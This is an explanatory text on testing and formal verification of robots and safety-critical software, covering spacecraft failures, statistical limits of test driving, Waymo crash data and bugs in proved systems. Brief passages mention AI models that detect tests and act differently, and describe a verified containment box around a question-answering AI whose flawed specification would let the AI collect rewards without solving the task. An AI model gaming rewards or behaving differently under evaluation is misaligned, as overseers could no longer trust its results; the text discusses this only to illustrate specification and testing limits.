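An integration test in ROS usually launches several nodes together, often with a simulator. ROS's *Writing Basic Integration Tests with launch_testing* explains that such tests are more complex to set up and run than unit tests. Integration tests find faults such as mismatched message types and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two programs finishes first.

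The warehouse robot can have an integration fault even if its threshold is correct. Suppose the distance sensor measures accurately, but each reading takes 0.1 seconds to reach the brake controller. At 2 m/s the robot travels 0.2 metres during the delay, so the reading is 0.2 metres too large when it arrives. When the pallet is 1.2 metres away, the controller receives a reading of 1.4 metres and accelerates. One cycle later the robot is 0.995 metres from the pallet and moving at 2.1 m/s. It needs 1.1025 metres to stop, so it hits the pallet at about 0.66 m/s.

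The sensor and the braking function each pass all their unit tests. The proof of the braking rule assumes that the distance reading is right, so it doesn't cover cases where the reading is wrong.

At this speed, the delay causes a wrong decision at any true distance from 1.1075 up to 1.3075 metres. The robot covers about the length of that range in each cycle, so almost any test drive towards a pallet would reveal the fault. A simulation would miss it if the simulator gave the controller the exact distance at every instant, because the simulated robot would then have no delay and would stop in time.

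Developers rely on simulation because it is cheap, repeatable and safe, and lets them search systematically for failures. The tool AmbieGen, for example, uses evolutionary search to generate virtual environments in which a robot is likely to fail. But simulators model friction, sensor noise and wear imperfectly, and human behaviour is even harder to model. Developers therefore also run *system tests*, in which the complete robot carries out its task, preferably on the real hardware.

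Developers keep a test that has found a fault as a regression test. ROS's documentation advises them to write a test that reproduces a bug before they fix it. The test should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. A test at 1.25 metres would then fail if a future programmer brought back the 1.2-metre threshold.

### Two spacecraft whose parts passed their tests

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on its first orbital test flight, without a crew. The capsule was supposed to copy the time from its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown, but a coding error made it copy the time hours too early. After the capsule separated from the rocket, its clock was so far ahead that the software skipped the engine burn needed to reach a stable orbit. Ground controllers commanded the burn manually, but the capsule used so much fuel that it could not reach the International Space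 Station.

Boeing had sent avionics boxes to the rocket maker's facility in Denver to test the capsule's software with the rocket, Aerospace America reports. But the joint simulations ended when the capsule separated, before the burn, which was due about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, said that running the test a few minutes longer would have uncovered the error, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*. Boeing had tested the mission in segments, partly because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours.

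During the flight, engineers searched for other errors and found one that could have been worse. The capsule discards its service module before re-entry, and the module then fires its thrusters to move clear. The software for this manoeuvre had the wrong map of thrusters and valves, so the module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Boeing had tested the software with an emulator, a simulated controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for engine firings. The emulator had the wrong map too, so the test passed. A joint review by NASA and Boeing identified 61 corrective and preventive actions, including better end-to-end tests and more realistic emulators.

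NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe meant to map water on the Moon, failed in a similar way in February 2025. NASA lost contact with it a day after launch. NPR (2026) obtained the official review through a freedom-of-information request and reported that the software had pointed the solar panels directly away from the Sun.

That review, NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), describes a component test that passed. Engineers at Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, checked that a positive command turned each panel's motor clockwise, as the interface document specified. But in the flight commands, positive meant anticlockwise. Someone noticed during the test that the panels turned in opposite directions. The team closed the query with a note that the flight software would account for this. Nobody then ran an end-to-end test of the panels with the final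 software.

The review board thought the team could have recovered from any single fault, given enough time. But a voltage alarm had too low a threshold and kept triggering resets. The team had corrected the panels' direction without updating the stored settings, so each reset turned the panels away from the Sun again. A power specialist had corrected the alarm threshold before launch, but the correction never made it into the final documentation or the software, so a unit test that took its expected value from that documentation would have passed.

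An end-to-end test or an attempted proof could have caught the panel error. The interface document was effectively a contract between the components, and a proof that the flight commands followed it would have failed.

### What running the machine adds

In a 2020 exchange on a system safety mailing list, one engineer argued that only running code on its target hardware can show that it is correct. Daniels (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, replied that supporters of correctness by construction had never denied that testing has a role. They argue that proof and careful inspection establish certain properties more efficiently. A few runs can't show that a program is correct, but the engineer was right that the hardware matters, because a test on the finished robot also exercises the compiler, the processor and the other components that a proof assumes are correct.

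A failed test is also easier to act on than a failed proof. A failed proof may mean that the program is wrong or that the invariant is too weak, as the students who tried to verify short algorithms discovered. When a test with a reliable oracle fails, developers have an actual faulty run that they can often repeat. During the Starliner flight, Boeing's engineers put the real thruster controller back in the laboratory, reran the separation sequence and identified the wrong map. They sent a correction to the capsule before it returned to Earth.

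Unit tests are especially useful for locating a fault. If the complete robot hits a pallet, the cause could be the sensor, the brakes, the braking rule or a delay between them. If the braking function fails at 1.25 metres when tested alone, the developer knows to look in that function.

### Where testing falls short

Since testers can rarely try every input, they divide the inputs into classes and test one member of each, assuming the program handles the rest the same way. The robot's specification puts every distance below 1.3075 metres in one class, because the right answer is always "brake". The faulty function splits this class at 1.2 metres, so a correct answer at 1.0 metres is no evidence that it will answer correctly at 1.25 metres. A tester who doesn't know about the fault can't know where the split is.

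Often nobody can say exactly what the right result is. A robot crossing a busy restaurant might have dozens of acceptable routes, and a tester can't list them all. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by comparing the results of several runs. For example, adding an obstacle to a map should never make the shortest route shorter. If it does, the tester knows the planner has a fault without knowing the length of the best route. But a planner that is consistently wrong can still pass this test.

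Robots also don't behave the same way every time. ROS does not deliver messages with fixed timing, so its documentation warns that tests that depend on timing or order will sometimes fail. Even simulators can give different results on different computers. A developer may dismiss a rare failure as a problem with the test, or never see it. A fault that appears in 2% of runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in any of ten runs.

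Other faults appear only after long use. Suppose the robot counts its control cycles in a signed 16-bit variable, which can't hold a number above 32,767. At ten cycles a second, the count overflows after about 55 minutes. If every test lasts ten minutes and starts by resetting the robot, even a thousand tests won't reach the overflow. The usual remedy is endurance testing, which runs the system continuously for a long period. Longer tests won't reveal every hidden behaviour, because some AI models can detect that they are being tested and act differently.

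### How developers test robots in practice

Few open-source robotics projects publish unit or integration tests with their code. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 controllers in 141 open-source ROS projects. It found signs of simulation in 78 projects, unit tests in 18 and integration tests in 7, and no evidence of testing in 51. The simulation figure is generous because it includes any project with files for a simulator. Only one project had predefined scenarios, and none had explicit oracles for its simulations. Developers seem mostly to have judged the simulated robot's behaviour by eye.

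The unit tests mainly checked basic things, such as whether parameters loaded correctly and whether the robot responded safely to outdated inputs. The researchers found no tests of how a controller behaves over time. In the code, only one of the controllers that solve an optimisation problem in each cycle had an explicit limit on how long the calculation could take. The warehouse robot's proof depends on such a limit, because it assumes that no more than 0.1 seconds pass between decisions.

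Developers report more testing than the open-source projects show. For *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020), García and colleagues surveyed people who build service robots. In the survey, 65% of respondents said they did integration testing very often or always, and 56% said the same of unit testing. Only 13% of the open-source projects had unit tests. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the two samples differ and some teams may not publish their tests. But people may also overstate how often they test.

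Research has concentrated on testing whole robots. In the literature review by Chur and colleagues, 43 papers dealt mainly with simulation, 7 with integration tests and 3 with unit tests. The reviewers found no robotics papers on statement coverage, branch coverage or MC/DC, which may be partly because these techniques are too routine to interest researchers. They worry, though, that relying on late tests of the complete robot makes faults harder to locate and more expensive to fix.

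A company choosing how to test its robots also has little published evidence on which methods find the most faults. Araujo and colleagues reviewed 195 studies, counting formal verification and runtime monitoring as well as ordinary tests. They found that many of the studies had no rigorous measure of how well the proposed technique worked, and very few reported trials in industry.

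## How much failure-free operation does a safety claim need?

Suppose the warehouse robot's developers drive the finished machine towards a pallet 3,000 times and it stops every time. If the approaches are independent and each has a probability p of collision, the chance of n approaches without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a robot that collides once in 1,000 approaches, the chance of 3,000 approaches without a collision is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that their robot collides less than once in 1,000 approaches.

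Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the general rule, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is very close to −p, so the developers need about 3/p clean trials. For 99% confidence, they need 4.6/p. If the robot collides once during the test, they need 4.7/p trials in total to support the original claim with 95% confidence. The same rule works for time. To show that a machine fails less than λ times an hour, engineers have to run it for 3/λ hours without a failure.

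The 95% means that a robot exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the robot is safe, which also depends on what the developers knew about the robot before the test.

### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

The best-known reliability target in safety engineering, the one for civil airliners, allows less than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours. By the 3/λ rule, demonstrating this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine running day and night, or 340 years on a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

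The same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for a way to reduce these numbers and found none. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* first considers reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how it improves as developers remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet a target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour missions after 23 bugs. But finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing, because it would so rarely cause a failure. For the other five programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

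They also considered having separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. Engineers could then establish an extremely low failure rate by testing each version a few million times. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by teams that never communicate will tend to fail on the same ones.

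Testing can't show that two versions fail independently either. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years will most likely show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can show which method produces the most reliable software at this level. To choose between proof and other methods, engineers therefore have to extrapolate from less reliable systems or argue from something other than experiment.

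Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After a thousand failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of completing another thousand without failure, and about one chance in a thousand of completing another million.

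Fixing bugs also brings diminishing returns, because the ones that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures reached 289 time units after testing for 22 times that long, and 1,054 units after testing for 70 times that long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

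Such reliable software could exist, but nobody can know they have it until it has been in use for a very long time. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by requiring less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. By the 3/p rule, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which a laboratory can manage.

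### Driving to the human fatality rate

Matching the safety of human drivers is an easier target. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, according to RAND, a US research organisation. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average speed of 25 mph, it works out to about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, roughly 270 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure in an airliner.

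*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, according to a 2016 calculation by RAND's Kalra and Paddock, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This follows from the 3/p rule, where p is the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

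A realistic test also has to allow for some deaths. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. For motorways, which are safer, *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites a figure of 6.62 billion test kilometres to show an improvement on one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Over that distance, a fleet could have four fatal accidents where human drivers would have ten, and the difference would still be statistically significant.

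Safety claims about less severe outcomes need far less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would have been enough to support a claim of matching that rate.

One objection to the calculation is that the test fleet could be larger than 100 cars. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads would mean launching the product before its safety had been verified, with other road users bearing the risk. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, make the general point that gathering enough real-world data to check an accident rate means fielding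 unverified systems for a long time.

### What Waymo's fleet has shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and the table's approximate counts are calculated from those figures. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a count, with the human crash rate treated as known.

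| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance can't plausibly explain reductions this large. The main doubt is whether the human figures are a fair comparison, and Waymo has been quite careful about this. It uses police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the total mileage of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

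Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, while about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, using a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The human rates also include drunk drivers and old cars, so they represent current traffic, not a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

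Empty taxis could also make the injury figures look better, since a car with nobody inside has fewer people to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

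An outside study found a smaller but still large reduction. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) judged which of 736 crashes involving automated cars were serious enough that a driver would probably have had to report them to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo's mileage was available.

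Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and does not compare them separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, we could only just approach 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate was lower than the human rate. This is only a rough estimate, because the national rate covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets.

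The same difficulty affects results from individual cities. Waymo (2026) reported no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. This is a 100% reduction, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same record. Under the 3/p rule, a crash-free record is only weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers until it covers enough miles for human drivers to have had about three crashes.

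Totals can also hide differences between types of crash. Waymo had 95% fewer intersection crashes that deployed an airbag than human drivers, but only 41% fewer rear-end crashes that did. An earlier peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles.

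### When past miles stop counting

The 3/p rule requires the trials to be independent. Three thousand approaches to the same pallet on the same dry floor provide little more evidence than one, because the software will do much the same thing each time. Butler and Finelli note that software doesn't wear out. Its failures are random only because its inputs are. If the robot has a fault that matters only on a wet floor, no number of dry approaches will reveal it. Cars in a fleet also share their software, so an unusual event such as a citywide power cut could cause hundreds of them to fail together. Counting each car's miles as independent evidence therefore overstates what the developers know.

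The trials must also resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert it for a different environment. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. The company's comparison with human drivers is sound for the cities it covers, but it can't by itself justify launching in Minneapolis.

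Finally, the software must stay the same. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Developers of driverless cars keep updating them, and even a small change can make a long record invalid as evidence of safety. A programmer might tidy up the warehouse robot's braking rule after a million successful stops and introduce the faulty 1.2-metre threshold. The robot would then hit the pallet on roughly every second approach.

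As Littlewood and Strigini observe, there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do. This is true even though most of the old code remains after an update, and the update doesn't usually make the system much worse. To be as confident as they were before the update, engineers need strong grounds for believing that it introduced no new fault. If their only evidence is failure-free operation, they have to start collecting it again.

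Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since dividing them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. It uses a separate assessment to decide whether each new release is safe. The pooled record is good evidence about the company's process for developing and checking software, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. At its current rate of a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have to run one version unchanged for about 16 months to cover 275 million miles.

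An update can also invalidate a proof, and engineers then have to repair it, as the seL4 team did even after small optimisations. But the effort this takes depends on the size of the change and the structure of the proof, whereas the amount of driving needed for a new test record depends on how rare the failure is.

### Getting by with fewer miles

Developers can run tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day could meet the target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour missions after about 16 months of testing, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed would take over a million years.

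Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that developers can now simulate very long tests. The limit then becomes how far developers trust the simulator and the test oracle. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that would make the robot crash, such as sensor delays, that doubt remains after a billion clean runs. Developers also have to repeat the runs when something changes, and Ghalan and colleagues note that altering one parameter means rerunning a whole simulation campaign.

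*Rare-event simulation* reduces the number of runs by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose there is oil on the warehouse floor in one approach out of 10,000, and the robot then collides half the time. Ordinary simulation would need about 60,000 runs to produce three collisions. With importance sampling, developers put oil on the floor in each of 1,000 runs, see about 500 collisions, and multiply the 50% collision rate by 1/10,000 to estimate one collision in 20,000 approaches. This estimate is reliable only if the developers know how often there is oil on the floor, the simulated oil behaves like real oil, and no dangerous condition is missing from their list.

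A related method, splitting, divides a rare failure into stages. The simulator saves the runs in which the robot stops unusually close to the pallet, restarts many copies from those moments, and checks which get closer still. If each of three stages has a probability of 1 in 100, the failure has a probability of 1 in a million, which a few thousand runs can estimate. Splitting works if the robot approaches failure gradually, so it doesn't help with a counter that works perfectly until it overflows. Littlewood and Strigini regard such abrupt failures as typical of software, where the cause is often an odd combination of events rather than too much of some measurable stress.

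Waymo has used simulation similarly. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results provide evidence about deaths, which the fleet data can't yet provide. But the reconstructed crashes include only situations that human drivers got wrong, so they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

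*Bayesian methods* combine test results with what engineers believed beforehand. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean ones is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ, where a and b describe the earlier belief. Roughly, b acts like hours of prior experience. If b is a million, another thousand clean hours hardly matter, and nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier belief. That belief needs its own evidence, and a company's record is a weak source. After eight successes in eight projects, with no other information, the chance that the ninth fails is still 10%.

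Proof can supply a stronger starting point. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that work to remove bugs, or to prove their absence, is evidence that a program may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail because of a design fault. Such work isn't direct evidence of any particular failure rate. Even a moderate probability of perfection makes a failure-free test far more informative. Engineers might be 90% sure that a program is perfect but have no idea how often it would fail if it weren't. After any period without failures, they can give it at least a 97% chance of running as long again without one, compared with 50% for the observer who started with no opinion. The worst case is a fault with about an even chance of appearing in each period.

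The 90% figure is the weak point, because engineers can't justify it from experience without data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such data.

Developers can also estimate the number of serious crashes from milder, more frequent events, such as hard braking or light collisions. This assumes that the ratio between the two is stable, and Waymo's figures suggest it may not be. The human benchmark has about one serious-injury crash for every 7.5 airbag crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 80 airbag crashes would correspond to 10 or 11 serious-injury crashes, but there were 3. The comparison is rough, since a pedestrian can be badly hurt without any airbag deploying. Here the method overestimated serious crashes, but it could just as easily underestimate them. A car that handles ordinary traffic smoothly but fails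 to recognise one rare kind of obstacle would have very few near misses before its first fatal crash.

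## How do systems with correctness proofs still fail?

Researchers have searched several proved systems for bugs and found quite a few, but traced none to a mistake in a proof's reasoning. A system with a valid proof can still fail for four reasons: the specification is wrong, an assumption about the environment is false, something in the trusted base is faulty, or the failure occurs in code that the proof doesn't cover.

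*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of distributed systems. Such systems run one service on several computers so that it can survive the loss of a machine. Each prototype has 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code and a computer-checked proof. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, writing tests, and using a tool that disturbs the network and the disk, for instance by duplicating messages. Two of the bugs were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and 11 were in what the researchers call the shim layer, mostly unproved code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and its users.

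### A proof of the wrong requirement

Russell and Norvig's cleaning robot, which dumps its dirt in order to collect it again, fails purely because of a bad specification. Suppose the specification requires the robot to collect at least 500 grams of dirt a day, but only 100 grams accumulate on the floor. A robot that picks up the same 100 grams five times meets the requirement, and a proof of this would be valid. No robot could meet the requirement without dumping dirt, so a synthesis tool whose model included the dumping action would generate this controller.

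Russell and colleagues recommend a requirement about the cleanliness of the floor instead. That is better, but a robot could still meet it by locking everyone out of the room. They observe that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

Even a very thorough proof doesn't rule out failure. *Verification / Security / Containment* (Kumar, 2019) describes a small program, proved correct down to its machine code, that acts as a secure box around a question-answering AI. The AI receives the product of two primes and has to return the primes. The box erases about half of the answers at random and rewards only correct answers that nobody will see, so the AI gains nothing by writing answers that manipulate their readers.

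The specification, about ten lines long, counts an answer as correct if its two numbers multiply to give the number in the question. For 15, "3 and 5" passes, but so does "1 and 15", unless the code that reads the answers rejects it. An AI in this box could collect every reward without factorising anything. Kumar presents the task as a toy, but it shows how a mistake in a short, readable specification can pass unchanged through every later stage of a proof.

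A specification can also leave out a requirement. When a client of a distributed system gets no reply, it sends its request again, so the servers have to detect duplicates. Otherwise a bank's customer might pay the same bill twice. IronFleet's servers detected duplicates, but its specification didn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

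IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had proved a property called linearizability, which they understood not to cover duplicates, and they added a comment to the code saying so. The researchers still counted it as a bug because most applications expect protection against duplicates. The two groups of specialists had read the same technical term differently, which is worrying because a specification is supposed to remove this kind of ambiguity.

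The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. The program was meant to check that a user who can see a post about a new photo can also see the photo. But it checked the post a second time instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

One way to find such gaps is to break the program deliberately and see if the proof still succeeds. This is mutation testing applied to the specification. For the warehouse robot, an engineer might delete the option to accelerate, so that the robot only brakes. The proof that d stays above zero still succeeds, which shows that the specification lacks a liveness property. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. To find the changes that exposed the missing requirement, it needed an average of 18 attempts in one IronFleet function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. The technique can therefore be slow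 unless a developer already suspects where the gap is.

### A false assumption about the world

On a wet floor, the warehouse robot's brakes might deliver only 1 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² that its proof assumes. Suppose the robot accelerates 1.3075 metres from the pallet, the shortest distance at which the proved rule allows it to, and so starts braking at 2.1 m/s with 1.1025 metres left. Braking at 1 m/s² over that distance reduces v² by 2 × 1 × 1.1025 = 2.205, from 4.41 to 2.205, so the robot hits the pallet at √2.205, or about 1.5 m/s.

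Even if the timing is luckier and the robot takes a reading just inside 1.3075 metres, it brakes at once and still hits the pallet at about 1.2 m/s.

A much smaller error in the assumption also causes a collision. If a robot starts braking at the last moment its proof allows, and its brakes deliver b′ instead of the assumed b, it hits the pallet at v√(1 − b′/b). With brakes 10% weaker than assumed, it hits the pallet at 32% of its original speed, or 0.66 m/s, and even with brakes 1% weaker, it hits at 0.21 m/s. The theorem guarantees only that the robot stops in time if everything is at least as good as assumed, so engineers have to add any safety margin themselves.

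They could redo the proof with b = 1. The threshold at 2 m/s then rises to 2.41 metres, and the result also covers dry floors, because the argument works for any braking of at least b. However, on a dry floor the robot starts to slow down about 1.1 metres earlier than it needs to. Somebody still has to decide whether 1 m/s² is low enough, and the obvious way is to test the brakes on a wet floor.

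A false assumption is especially hard to notice when the program and the proof share it. Suppose the control cycle takes 0.2 seconds, but everyone on the team believes it takes 0.1. The programmer uses 0.1 in the braking rule, the engineer doing the proof uses 0.1 in the model, and the proof succeeds. At the limit of the braking rule, the robot accelerates for twice as long as intended and hits the pallet at 1.1 m/s, even on a dry floor.

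Russell and colleagues point out that a system can also meet its requirement but do harm because an assumption is false. For example, the warehouse robot might have to stay still whenever its sensor reports an obstacle. If dust covers the sensor and makes it report an obstacle constantly, the robot stands in the aisle all day and blocks everyone else without breaking the rule.

Several of the bugs in the distributed systems came from false assumptions. Chapar uses published algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a message but not the message itself. A lost update could prevent later ones from taking effect.

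Verdi's proof did not cover how much memory the code needed. One function, which a tool had generated from proved code, called itself repeatedly to build a list of the updates that a lagging server had missed. The function's logic was correct, but if the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The lagging server could then crash the next leader in the same way, until the whole system was down.

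A simulation may not reveal a false assumption, because the simulator's designers can make the same simplifications as the engineers who wrote the proof. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) studied a robot designed to capture debris in orbit. It uses a camera to choose a point on the debris, grasps that point with an arm and gripper, and pulls the debris closer. The software already existed when they began, so any proof had to be about finished code.

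Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, summarise a study in which researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for a robot, on matters such as choosing the best grasping point, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. The researchers checked the design with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and used runtime monitors to check the running system. They then injected faults, which the monitors detected, and ran the robot in simulation and on a physical testbed. The limits of the physical hardware affected some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The study covers only one robot, but it's a good reason to repeat simulated tests on real equipment even after a successful proof.

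### Faults in the trusted base

The program that checks a proof can have bugs. IronFleet's build tool ran a verifier on each source file and searched the verifier's output for errors. If the prover inside the verifier crashed, the tool failed to detect the crash message and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false.

This could easily have happened, because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover couldn't start. Together, the two faults could have led a developer to believe that any program was correct. Because of a third fault, in another tool, a user who interrupted the verifier was told that it had found no errors. None of the three faults was in the part that does the logical reasoning. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the tools programs that are known to be wrong and checking that the tools reject them.

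A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can also introduce errors that a proof about the source code does not cover. If engineers prove the braking rule's source code correct but the compiler mistranslates a comparison, the robot may accelerate when the proved program would brake. To address this, the seL4 team proved that the compiled kernel matches its source code, but most projects trust the compiler.

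Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested that trust. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong, so they didn't have to work out the right answer in advance. This comparison would fail if several compilers made the same mistake, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often did. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

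In three years of testing for "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers", researchers reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two open-source compilers they tested most. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. Two of the bugs in CompCert came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field that holds a number from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit, and CompCert generated an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the value, as CompCert's developers had expected it would, so this fault stopped the build instead of producing a faulty program.

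Engineers can shrink the trusted base by verifying more of the system. Kumar describes a 2018 demonstration in which a verified compiler ran on a verified processor, so the proofs covered the program, the compiler, the supporting software and the processor's design. The engineers still had to trust the external memory, the tools that turn the processor's design into a physical circuit, and the formal requirements. Kumar says this approach is feasible for complex systems with good specifications, but very far from how people normally develop software.

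### Code that nobody proved

Six more bugs were in CompCert's front end, the part that first reads and interprets a program. The proof didn't cover the front end at the time. In one case, a function had to check whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The answer is always yes, but the compiled function returned no. Partly in response to these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

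Verdi had similar bugs in its shim layer. When saving data, a server deleted the old copy on disk before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could destroy both. Another bug let a client hide extra commands inside a request. In all, nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make servers crash or hang, which is particularly bad for systems meant to keep running when a machine fails.

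A fault in unproved code also interrupted a space mission. In May 1999, NASA handed control of its Deep Space 1 probe to Remote Agent, an AI program that made its own plans from high-level goals. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they had used a model checker two years earlier on part of the Executive, the component that carries out the plans. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took roughly 12 person-weeks. Each search then took no more than 20 seconds.

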